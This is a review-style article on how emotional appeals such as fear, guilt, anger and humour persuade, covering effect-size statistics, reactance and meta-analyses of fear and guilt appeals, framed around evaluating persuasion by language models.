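# Emotional persuasion by language models: which tactics they use and how well they work

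## What emotional appeals are and how their effects are measured

An emotional appeal is a message that tries to persuade by arousing a particular feeling, such as fear, guilt, anger or hope. Charities, health agencies, advertisers and political campaigns use such appeals, and psychologists have run experiments on them for decades. Large language models can now write them too. It is hard to tell from the literature how well these appeals work, or whether a model's work better than a person's, because researchers use the same words for different things and report their results on different scales.

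Suppose a town's volunteer ambulance service wants residents to give $20. A factual letter would state how many calls the crew answers each year and what equipment $20 buys. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes the typical form of a fear appeal: if you do not do as we recommend, something very bad will happen. The ambulance service might write: "If this ambulance stops, the next one is forty minutes away. Your father's heart will not wait forty minutes. Twenty dollars keeps it on the road." The last sentence is an efficacy statement, the part of a fear appeal that says the danger is avoidable and the reader is able to avoid it. A guilt appeal might read: "Your neighbours give up their nights to drive this ambulance. You have lived here six years and have never given anything."

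An emotional appeal is a feature of the text, distinct from what the reader feels, and either can occur without the other. For example, a letter can contain a fear appeal without frightening anyone. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) made this distinction in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, a review of 1,149 studies of message design. They excluded research on emotional states such as guilt and anger because it does not bear directly on the choices a writer faces.

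### When an appeal to feeling is manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion by AI systems, which uses facts and reasons that the audience can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Emotional appeals can fall into either category.

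King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that gives a person facts about a health decision with one that "uses fear to pressure you" into a bad one. This contrast leaves out warnings that are frightening but also true and relevant, which are common. If the next ambulance really is forty minutes away, a frightening letter that says so reports a fact that bears on the decision, and some fear is a sensible response. The LibreTexts textbook page *Legitimate Appeals to Emotion* makes the same point about anger, which is fitting when someone has badly abused a subordinate but not when someone is three minutes late for a meeting after stopping to help at an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) goes further, saying that graphic pictures of what smoking does are not obviously manipulative even when they give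 the viewer no new information.

There is no agreement on what makes an appeal manipulative. Most of the accounts in the encyclopedia treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. One version of the bypassing account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which fits guilt trips badly because their targets usually notice them. Under the trickery account, an appeal is manipulative if it produces inappropriate or excessive guilt, so the guilt letter is manipulative if nobody had ever asked this resident for money before. Under the pressure account, the letter could be manipulative even if the resident has something to feel guilty about, because the appeal works by making refusal uncomfortable.

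Some definitions also depend on what the persuader knows or intends. The philosopher Claudia Mills, for instance, describes a manipulator who knows that the reasons on offer are bad. This test is hard to apply to a language model, whose knowledge and intentions are in dispute. It is easier to ask whether the belief or feeling that the message produces fits the facts. Michael Klenk's account may also apply to models, since it describes a manipulator who is careless about whether a method of influence shows people any real reasons.

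Evaluators of language models mostly count manipulative cues, which are features of a text, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency, that they treat as signs of manipulation. Counting is easy and repeatable. But a count of every appeal to fear will include truthful warnings, so a high count is weaker evidence of manipulation than it seems.

### Rate of use and persuasive success

A tactic's rate of use is how often a model produces it. Its persuasive success is how far people's beliefs or actions change after the message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study based on the definitions above, calls these propensity and efficacy.

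How often a model uses an emotional appeal can be a poor guide to how well the appeal works. Suppose one model puts guilt into 40 of every 100 fundraising letters, and those letters raise no more money than factual ones. Another model uses guilt in only 2 of every 100 letters, but those 2 raise much more. Anyone who looked only at the text would worry about the wrong model. An audit of model output can establish how often a tactic is used, but measuring whether it persuades requires human readers, preferably with an experimenter randomly choosing which of them get the appeal. Records from deployed apps cover real users with real stakes, but they usually lack a randomly chosen group that didn't get the tactic, so it is hard to know what users would have done without it.

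### Putting results on one scale

One experimenter records opinions on a 7-point scale, another on a 0 to 100 scale, and a third counts donations. To compare them, researchers use a standardized effect size, usually Cohen's d:

d = (mean of the appeal group − mean of the comparison group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The pooled version combines the spread of both groups, weighted by their sizes n₁ and n₂:

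pooled SD = √[((n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Small samples make d slightly too large. Hedges' g corrects this by multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9) (Lakens, 2013, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*). The correction lowers d by about 4% with 20 participants in total, but by less than half a percent with 200, where d and g are interchangeable for most purposes.

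Many papers give some other statistic, which the reader can convert. The invented results below all come to the same d.

| What the researchers report | Conversion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two means | difference ÷ pooled SD | 5.6 against 5.0 on a 7-point scale, SD 2.0: d = 0.30 |
| A correlation, r, between getting the appeal and the outcome | d = 2r/√(1 − r²) | r = .15: d ≈ 0.30 |
| An odds ratio | d ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3/π | 30% donate against 20%, odds ratio 1.71: d ≈ 0.30 |
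| A percentage-point shift on a 0 to 100 scale | shift ÷ the scale's SD | 7.5 points, SD 25: d = 0.30 |

These conversions are approximate. The one for r assumes two groups of equal size. The one for odds ratios assumes that each yes-or-no outcome reflects an underlying continuous inclination that follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. The last row depends heavily on the spread of answers. On a divisive topic, where people crowd towards both ends of the scale, the standard deviation might be 35, and the same 7.5 points would equal only 0.21 standard deviations. A result of 7.5 "percentage points" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a shift in average agreement or a rise in the share of people who donate.

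The choice of standard deviation can also make an effect look larger when an experiment questions the same people before and after a message. Some researchers divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, which is usually smaller than the standard deviation of the scores because people who start high tend to finish high. Lakens calls the result d_z. If the answers before and after correlate at .8, the same average change gives a d of 0.30 but a d_z of 0.47.

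A d of 0.30 falls between Cohen's labels of small (0.2) and medium (0.5), with large at 0.8. These labels are arbitrary, and Lakens points out that even a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal if the outcome were suicide. The effect is easier to interpret as the probability that a randomly chosen person from the appeal group scores higher than one from the comparison group. If scores follow a normal curve with equal spread in both groups, that probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At d = 0 it is 50%, and at d = 0.29 it is about 58%. For d = 0.50, *Investigative Interviewing Research* gives 63.8%, with the two groups' scores overlapping by about 80%. An effect can therefore be real and bring in more money for a fundraiser even when most individual responses are hard to predict.

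### The comparison group

The value of d depends on what a message is compared with. Suppose 10% of residents give to the ambulance service when they get no letter, 18% after the factual letter, 21% after a gently worded guilt letter and 20% after a harsh one. The harsh letter's d is about 0.45 compared with no letter, 0.07 compared with the factual letter and −0.03 compared with the gentle one. All three figures are correct, but they measure the effects of different choices: sending a letter at all, using guilt instead of facts, and wording the guilt appeal more harshly.

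O'Keefe and Hoeken compared only one form of message with another, so they excluded a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of fear appeals by Tannenbaum and colleagues, which compared some appeals with no message and others with milder messages. They also warn against a common misreading of their own small numbers. Two messages may differ little because both persuade well, so a small difference doesn't show that persuasion fails.

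Comparisons between models and people also depend on the control group. A model's appeal tested against no message will tend to look stronger than a human appeal tested against a milder human appeal, even if the two are equally persuasive. A fair test uses the same control group for both, or compares them directly on the same request.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A meta-analysis produces an average effect and, around it, a 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values for that average. It does not show how much the effect varies from one study to the next. For that a reader needs the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study is expected to fall. In its usual form the calculation is:

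prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the uncertainty of the average, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. If the average d is 0.30, with an SE of 0.05 and a τ of 0.25, the confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.40, well above zero, while the prediction interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.81. More studies would shrink the SE and the confidence interval but would not change τ.

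O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures include many real cases of this. For example, stories persuade slightly better than non-narrative messages on average (r = .067, confidence interval .028 to .105), but the prediction interval runs from −.107 to .237, so a story could do worse in a given case. The statistic I² can't replace the prediction interval, because it measures the proportion of observed variation that comes from differences between studies, not how far apart the effects are.

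Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, also recommend reporting the share of comparable studies expected to show a worthwhile benefit or harm. In the invented example, about 12% of true effects would lie below zero. Such figures are rough when there are few studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken set a minimum of ten, and *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* urges caution even where the method performs correctly on average. The interval also describes the average effect in each study, so some readers may move away from the message's position even when the study's overall effect is positive.

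### Reactance and the meanings of backfire

The usual explanation for appeals that go wrong is reactance, the anger and counter-arguing that arise when people feel a message is trying to control them. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) reviews a version in which a person first sees a threat to some freedom, then feels anger and has negative thoughts, and then tries to restore the freedom. People can do this directly, by doing the opposite of what the message recommends, or indirectly, in ways such as denying that there is a problem or thinking less of whoever sent the message.

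For years researchers inferred reactance from a message's failure to persuade, the very thing reactance was supposed to explain. They now measure it by having participants rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them and list their thoughts, which coders sort into supportive, neutral and negative. Participants also rate how much the message threatened their freedom, because it could have annoyed them for other reasons, such as bad grammar. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), which pools 33 studies, links controlling language to more anger (r = .21) and more negative thoughts (r = .17), and links both to less persuasion. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached broadly similar conclusions for health messages, though results varied widely between studies.

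Reactance often weakens an effect without reversing it. *Effects of Fear and Humor Appeals in Public Service Announcements* reports an estimate by Dillard, Kim and Li that fear messages about sugary drinks could have been 17% more persuasive without reactance. Researchers and commentators use the word "backfire" for at least three different results, so whether this counts as one depends on the definition.

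In the strict sense, an appeal backfires when it moves people away from its goal. A fundraising letter backfires if 10% of residents donate without it and 7% donate after receiving it. Researchers can detect this only with a control group that gets no persuasive message. *The effects of HIV testing advocacy messages on test acceptance* compared one-sided and two-sided messages urging women to take an HIV test with information alone. Women who received the one-sided message were less likely to accept the test than those who received only information, particularly if they saw large obstacles to testing. A comparison of the two persuasive messages alone would have missed this harm.

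In a weaker sense, an appeal backfires when it does worse than a less emotional one. The harsh guilt letter doubles giving but still backfires in this sense, because its donation rate is 20% and the gentle version's is 21%. In a still weaker sense, an appeal backfires when it succeeds but harms the sender in other ways. For example, the resident gives the $20, resents the letter and ignores the next three. A researcher who records only the donation will count that letter as a success. To detect the harm, the researcher has to also ask about anger and trust, or follow the same people for longer.

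Some reported backfires are probably not real. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* cites two warnings from Swire-Thompson and colleagues, who studied corrections of misinformation. Most studies of corrections that found a backfire measured belief with a single question, which leaves a lot of room for error, and participants may have guessed the purpose of the experiment and answered accordingly.

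## Meta-analyses of fear appeals written by people

Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether frightening people changes what they do. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers them ineffective. Each side has a meta-analysis that supports it. Both sides accept that a fear appeal works better when readers believe they can escape the danger. They disagree about whether an appeal still works a little, does nothing or backfires when readers don't believe this.

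### From threat to action or defence

Much of the argument concerns the extended parallel process model, which communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. Suppose a clinic writes to smokers: "If you keep smoking, there is a good chance it will kill you." According to the description of the model in *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza*, each reader makes two judgements, one after the other.

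The first is about how bad the threatened outcome would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to the reader (susceptibility). A smoker who thinks only heavier smokers get cancer will ignore the letter. Such a reader does not go on to consider whether quitting would help, according to *A Tailored Motivational Messages Library for a Mobile Health Sleep Behavior Change*.

Readers who do feel threatened then judge two kinds of efficacy. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would avert the danger, here that quitting would lower the risk even after thirty years of smoking. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can take that action. Readers who hold both beliefs act against the danger by trying to quit, which the model calls danger control. Those who lack either belief are still frightened but see no way out, so they deal with the fear instead. They may deny the risk,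 avoid the subject or throw the letter away. The model calls this fear control, which can look like reactance but comes from helplessness.

The model therefore implies an interaction between threat and efficacy, in which more threat should help persuade readers who have high efficacy but fail with everyone else. The weak version of this claim is that a fear appeal without an efficacy statement has a smaller effect or none, and the strong version is that it backfires.

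### The average effect

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), tested both versions on what was then the largest collection of fear-appeal experiments. They screened 430 reports and kept 127, some of them unpublished, which covered 248 independent samples and 27,372 people. On average, the fear appeals moved people in the intended direction by d = 0.29 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). They checked for publication bias and found no sign of it.

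Depending on the study, the comparison group got no message, a neutral message or a milder fear appeal. When a study had more than one of these groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues chose the one with no message first, then the neutral one, then the milder appeal. This may be one reason why 0.29 is larger than the typical difference between two versions of a message in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review. It also makes the figure hard to use as a benchmark for language models.

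Tannenbaum and colleagues also averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one number per sample, although 170 of the 248 samples had measured only one of the three. They justified this partly by noting that the three measures agreed closely in the 17 samples that had all of them. Behaviour was often self-reported, such as whether people said they had sought help because of the message.

In the 71 samples where researchers asked about fear, the appeal groups reported a full standard deviation more fear than the comparison groups (d = 1.00), a much larger effect than the appeals had on persuasion. The gap was even wider for road safety. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found that threatening messages increased drivers' fear (r = .64, or a d of about 1.7). Yet across the 27 driving-safety samples in *Appealing to Fear*,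 the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was only 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero. The two analyses cover different sets of studies, but together they suggest that a reader's fear is a poor measure of whether an appeal succeeded.

The effects also varied widely between studies (I² = 85%). A rough calculation from I² and the published confidence interval puts τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, near 0.5. The prediction interval would then run from about −0.7 to 1.2. If the true effects are normally distributed, roughly a quarter of them are below zero.

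### What made fear appeals stronger

Tannenbaum and colleagues then examined which messages, recommended behaviours and audiences were associated with larger effects. They treated two categories as different only if their confidence intervals did not overlap.

| Category | Average d | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
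| Stresses both severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Recommends detection, such as screening | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.49 | 40 |
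| Recommends prevention or health promotion | 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 208 |
| Audience in a collectivist country | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.66 | 29 |
| Audience in an individualist country | 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.33 | 219 |
| Audience not yet doing what the message recommends | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.40 | 150 |
| Audience already doing it | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.54 | 30 |

Efficacy statements roughly doubled the effect, and so did asking for a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination. Effects were about 0.03 larger for each additional ten percentage points of women in the sample. The difference in effect between collectivist and individualist countries was nearly as large as the difference efficacy statements made, but only 29 samples came from collectivist countries and the intervals overlap.

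Written appeals worked at least as well as pictures and videos (effect sizes of 0.36 and 0.20, with overlapping intervals). These findings are therefore more relevant to text from a language model than they would be if fear appeals depended on graphic images.

These comparisons are mostly between different studies, so they can't show what caused the differences. For example, researchers who ask for one-time actions may also choose easier topics or more willing audiences. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary these features directly.

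### Whether fear appeals backfire

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. This conclusion is about the average effect in each category they tested. Messages without an efficacy statement still had a positive average effect, which counts against the claim that fear appeals work only with such a statement and supports the weaker claim that they work better with one.

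Their conclusion is compatible with some fear appeals backfiring. If about a quarter of the true effects are negative, the appeals in many studies probably did worse than the comparison, for reasons that none of the tested categories captured. The average effect was negative (−0.11) for one combination of features, messages that mentioned death while urging people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as tanning. The confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with a fair-sized harm and with a small benefit. Doing worse than the comparison is also not always a backfire in the strict sense, since some comparison groups read a milder fear appeal.

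Another old idea is that fear makes a message more persuasive up to a point, then less persuasive because people turn away. Testing this properly requires at least three levels of fear in the same study, which only 21 samples had. On average, high-fear messages did about as well as moderate ones (d = −0.05). Tannenbaum and colleagues take this to mean that extra fear neither helps nor harms persuasion. The evidence that it does no harm is weak, since the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24 and individual results ranged from −2.58 to 1.06.

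Within each person, the effect of fear on persuasion may also reverse at some level of fear, which comparisons between groups can't detect. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, cite experiments that measured the same people at different levels of fear and found a curved relationship between fear and persuasion.

### The case against fear appeals

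*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used much stricter criteria. It included only experiments that measured behaviour and gave different people each of the four combinations of high or low threat and high or low efficacy. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Witte's model predicts this interaction.

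Later writers disagree about whether these six studies show a backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues list the analysis among those that found negative effects. The textbook chapter *Fear Appeals* cites it for the claim that high threat with low efficacy can push people into behaviour that damages their health. But Bigsby and Albarracín describe the overall effect it found on behaviour as null (d = 0.11). A finding that threat works only under high efficacy fits either reading, and six studies are too few to show which is right.

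Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) again criticised fear appeals in *Ignoring Theory and Misinterpreting Evidence*, arguing that they work only in "specific, rare circumstances" and that people with low efficacy react defensively. Several researchers replied. In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour* (2018), Malouff reduces the case to two premises: no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals change health behaviour without high self-efficacy, and smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. If both are true, frightening smokers is mostly a waste of effort. But the first premise is about a lack of evidence, which carries little weight when so few experiments have tested the question.

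More recent experiments have not clearly favoured either side. *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot* varied threat and efficacy in messages about vaccination and checked 30 days later who had been vaccinated. The messages raised fear and both kinds of efficacy. High-efficacy messages improved attitudes and intentions, but high-threat messages improved neither, and nothing affected vaccination itself. Threat and efficacy did not interact for any outcome. These results fit poorly with both Witte's model and the view that fear helps on average.

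Studies from the COVID-19 pandemic support the same conclusion, but their evidence is weaker. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, people who read a more threatening article had almost the same intentions as people who read a milder one. But the more threatening article raised their sense of threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the study barely tested the effect of added threat. *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance* reports that perceived efficacy predicted people's intentions and perceived threat did not. These are associations among people's beliefs and intentions, so they don't show how a more frightening message would have affected people.

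### What divides the two sides

The two meta-analyses differ mainly in which studies they included. Tannenbaum and colleagues accepted any experiment that varied how frightening the message was, which gave them a precise average over very different cases. Peters and colleagues accepted only studies with the one design that can test the interaction directly, which left them with very little data.

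Critics of fear appeals want evidence of changed behaviour because, as the flu experiment shows, a message can improve intentions without getting anyone vaccinated. Tannenbaum and colleagues also analysed attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately and report broadly consistent results, with some exceptions. Messages that stressed only severity clearly shifted attitudes and intentions, but the confidence interval for behaviour ran from −0.08 to 0.42, which includes zero.

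Neither side has much of the evidence needed to settle the dispute over whether fear appeals backfire. An experiment that crosses high and low threat with high and low efficacy may give every participant a persuasive message. Without an untreated group, researchers can't distinguish an appeal that did harm from one that helped less than the others.

Witte's model is about what readers believe, but Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether the text contained an efficacy statement. Many people already know that a seat belt works and that they can fasten one, so a frightening message with no efficacy statement can work on them without contradicting the model. The average of 0.21 for such messages therefore refutes the idea that leaving out the statement makes a fear appeal backfire, but it is much weaker evidence against the critics' main claim, which is about people who feel helpless.

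### Which efficacy statements help

*Appealing to Fear* grouped together messages that didn't mention efficacy and messages that actively undermined it. Some of the most striking differences in its data come from messages that undermined it. Smalec and Klingle's messages urged people with bulimia to seek help. The fear appeal had an effect of 1.40 when the message said this would be easy and −0.60 when it said this would probably be difficult. Smerecnik and Ruiter's messages about HIV had an effect of 0.76 when they told readers that condoms prevent infection and −0.19 when they stressed that infection is possible even with a condom. The samples are tiny, with 22 and 30 people per comparison, and the results are evidence about discouraging people rather than about leaving efficacy out.

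Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two, and also separated statements that the action works (response efficacy) from statements that the reader can do it (self-efficacy). Their analysis covers 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, with only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. The average effect was 0.31, close to the earlier figure, but it does not independently confirm that figure because most of the studies are the same.

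Only positive statements about response efficacy made a reliable difference. Fear appeals that contained one had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that did not mention response efficacy. The average was 0.29 with a positive statement about self-efficacy and 0.31 without any. Fear appeals that cast doubt on the recommended action still had a positive average effect (0.23), based on only 17 comparisons. Messages that told readers the action would be hard for them had the lowest average effect (0.09), based on ten comparisons and with a confidence interval that includes zero.

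Bigsby and Albarracín then looked at the 19 comparisons that varied efficacy within a fear appeal. Adding efficacy information raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79 compared with leaving it out or making it negative. Statements about response efficacy alone did about as well as both kinds together (0.73 against 0.81). The 0.79 figure is close to the 0.71 Peters and colleagues found, and far larger than the 0.22 gap between the two categories in *Appealing to Fear*. It is probably larger partly because some of the weaker versions were discouraging, which exaggerates the benefit of an encouraging sentence.

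The case against self-efficacy statements, which tell people "you can do this", is weak because researchers nearly always vary them together with response-efficacy statements, which say that the action works. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one study that varied them separately, in which Wurtele and Maddux tried to persuade women to exercise. The fear appeal had an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy statement, 0.75 with response efficacy, −0.11 with self-efficacy and 1.22 with both. Each comparison had only 40 women, so much of this variation could be due to chance. The advice to always include a statement that the action works is still sound.

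Bigsby and Albarracín also report an I² of only 23% and conclude that most of the variation between studies was due to chance. If so, few appeals would backfire. But the 23% is hard to reconcile with the 85% from a largely overlapping set of studies. The lower figure may be an artefact, because it seems to come from a model whose weights already allow for real differences between studies.

### One warning, two predictions

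Suppose that 20% of smokers would try to quit this year without the clinic's letter. One group gets a letter with only the warning that smoking may kill them. Another gets the same warning plus an efficacy statement: "Stopping sharply lowers that risk, and our nurse will phone you every week while you do it." The first half of that statement is about response efficacy and the second is about self-efficacy. The table converts the published effect sizes into quit attempts, on the assumption that those effects apply to this outcome and that these smokers doubt they can quit.

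| Prediction based on | No letter | Warning alone | Warning with efficacy statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 20% | 27% | 35% |
| Peters and colleagues | 20% | 20% or lower | up to 48% |

The 48% comes from applying the efficacy effect of 0.71 to a warning that has no effect by itself. It is almost certainly too high for something as difficult as quitting smoking, and it extrapolates a long way from six studies. Still, sending the longer letter is the better choice in both rows.

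The two views disagree mainly about the middle column. On the first view, the bare warning persuades 7 more smokers in every 100 to try to quit. On the second, it has no effect or makes some of them stop thinking about the risk. To detect a rise from 20% to 27% with 80% power, experimenters would need about 570 smokers in each group. They would also have to ask the smokers beforehand how confident they were that they could quit, because both sides expect the bare warning to work on those who are already confident.

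## Meta-analyses of guilt, anger, humour and other appeals

Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples of fear appeals, whereas the main meta-analysis of guilt appeals covers 26 studies and one meta-analysis of hope appeals covers 15. With so few studies, the average depends heavily on which experiments a researcher includes. For guilt, published averages range from d = 0.19 to above 1, partly because some researchers pooled messages meant to arouse guilt and others pooled experiments on people who already felt guilty.

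### Guilt appeals and guilty people

In *When guilt works*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared guilt appeals with neutral controls. They started with 1,168 articles and discarded 1,014 that lacked such a control. The 26 studies they kept, with 7,512 participants, had an average effect size (g) of 0.19 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28).

That average combines seven outcomes, including guilt itself. The appeals raised guilt by 0.46, intentions by 0.29, behaviour by 0.16 and attitudes by 0.14, and had almost no effect on other emotions or on people's thoughts. Averaging only attitudes, intentions and behaviour gives about 0.20, so including the other outcomes changes the overall average little.

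The spread of effects is a bigger problem. Peng and colleagues estimate the variance of the true effects (τ²) at 0.24, which implies a prediction interval of roughly −0.8 to 1.2, with about a third of effects below zero. Part of this spread comes from combining different outcomes from the same study, so the studies themselves probably differ somewhat less.

Guilt appeals seem to work less well when they blame the reader. Appeals that only described someone's suffering had an average effect of 0.36, while those that held the reader responsible averaged 0.08. The ambulance letter with the line "you have lived here six years and have never given anything" is the weaker kind. Peng and colleagues suggest that readers can admit causing harm and still reject the blame by justifying what they did. They also note that people can feel guilty about suffering they did not cause, out of a sense of social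 duty.

Appeals seem to work better when they tell readers how to make amends. Those that did had an average effect of 0.22, compared with −0.20 for those that didn't, though the negative figure comes from only three studies. Efficacy statements have a similar benefit in fear appeals.

Both findings are uncertain, because their confidence intervals included zero when Peng and colleagues put the moderators into one regression. The interval ran from −0.60 to 0.04 for blame and from −0.44 to 1.56 for a remedy. They also report that appeals work less well when readers are told they could have controlled the cause, but the interval for that coefficient runs from −2.54 to 2.24, so it doesn't support an effect in either direction.

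Appeals that used text alone had an average effect of 0.32, compared with 0.18 for text with images. The average was 0.21 immediately after the appeal, 0.13 within a week and −0.03 later, though only one study measured the effect that late. The average was 0.01 in the four unpublished studies and 0.22 in the published ones, so the true average may be below 0.19 even though formal tests found no publication bias.

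In *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021), Turner and Rains found that more intense guilt appeals aroused more guilt (r = .29, d about 0.61) and, across the eight effects available, more anger (r = .24, d about 0.49). The appeals that aroused the most guilt did not change attitudes and intentions more than the others, and a curve fitted the data no better than a straight line. Turner and Rains found the same result with a second measure of guilt. With about two dozen effects, they could have missed a modest relationship.

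Peng and colleagues cite an older analysis by O'Keefe in which more explicit guilt appeals were less persuasive than milder ones (r = −.26). The analysis covered only five studies, but the anger that Turner and Rains found is a plausible reason for the result.

The larger figures for guilt come from different evidence. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (Boster, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) pooled 47 effects of experienced guilt and found a correlation of .26 (d about 0.54), or .35 after statistical corrections. According to Peng and colleagues, these experiments test whether people comply with a request after a transgression, such as agreeing to do a favour for someone whose camera they think they have just broken. A letter writer can't set up such a situation, and people may help afterwards for reasons other than guilt, such as wanting to look good again.

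Boster and colleagues found that guilt increases compliance, whereas Turner and Rains found that extra guilt does not make appeals more persuasive. Both findings can be true, because guilt about something a person has just done may work differently from guilt that a stranger tries to induce through a message, especially if the message also makes the reader angry.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions* (Xu and Guo, 2018) reports the largest effect, an r of .49 (a d of about 1.12), from eight studies with 2,061 people. Peng and colleagues object that several of these studies varied factors not intended to arouse guilt, such as perceptions of social norms. Their own average for health was −0.01, from just two studies. The d of 1.12 is therefore a poor benchmark for guilt messages.

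### Anger

*Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) pooled 55 studies with 6,805 people. Each study compared people who had been deliberately made angry with people in an equivalent but neutral condition. The attempts to arouse anger worked (r = .42, d about 0.93) but had little persuasive effect. The average correlation was −.03 for attitudes and .06 for intentions, neither reliably different from zero, and .15 for behaviour (confidence interval .01 to .28).

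The result for behaviour is weak evidence about letters or leaflets, because 11 of the 13 studies behind it were about negotiations. In a negotiation, the anger arises in a direct exchange between people, and the behaviour is a concession, often made with someone else's money.

The effects on attitudes varied more from study to study, so Walter and colleagues looked at when anger helps. They distinguished relevant anger, which is about the subject of the message, from ambient anger, which people bring with them from something else. If a tenants' union wants signatures on a petition, a leaflet about a landlord's hidden fees would arouse relevant anger, while a film about cruelty to animals, shown just before the request, would arouse ambient anger. Relevant anger had almost no average effect on attitudes (r = .03), and ambient anger made them slightly less favourable to the message (r = −.09).

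In the 11 studies that tested both strong and weak arguments, anger improved attitudes when the arguments were strong (r = .09) but not when they were weak (r = −.05). This fits the idea that anger makes people examine a message more closely. The average effect was also positive (.07) when the message said that the recommended action would work, and negative (−.08) when it didn't say so.

Too much anger seems to make an appeal less persuasive. Across 12 studies, anger had small positive effects when experimenters raised it by less than about 0.4 standard deviations. Beyond that point, the effects shrank and then turned negative. At higher levels of anger, the strength of the arguments no longer made a detectable difference, perhaps because very angry people stop weighing them. The exact shape of this relationship is uncertain because 12 studies are few for fitting a curve.

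Even under the favourable conditions, d was only about 0.2. Anger is also easier to defend under those conditions, since the grievance is relevant, the argument is sound and there is something useful to do. Walter and colleagues left out messages that annoyed people by accident, such as overdone guilt appeals, so their averages don't cover the anger that Turner and Rains found.

### Humour, sex and the ranking of advertising appeals

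*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) pooled 89 studies of humour and found a weak positive effect on persuasion (r = .13, d about 0.26). Advertising researchers report much larger effects. *A Comparative and Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Advertising Appeals* (Hornik and Miniero, 2010) drew on 703 articles to compare advertisements that used seven kinds of appeal with advertisements without them. It defined persuasion broadly, as attitudes to the product or brand, intentions to buy and actual choices.

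The table converts their correlations to d and sets them beside O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures for the nearest equivalent message feature.

| Appeal | Persuasion, Hornik and Miniero | Liking of the advertisement, Hornik and Miniero | Persuasion, O'Keefe and Hoeken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Humour | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Comparison with a competitor | 0.39 | 0.30 | not covered |
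| Fear | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 (strong against weak threat) |
| Stating what the buyer gains | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.03 (gains against losses) |
| Metaphor | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Presenting both sides | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

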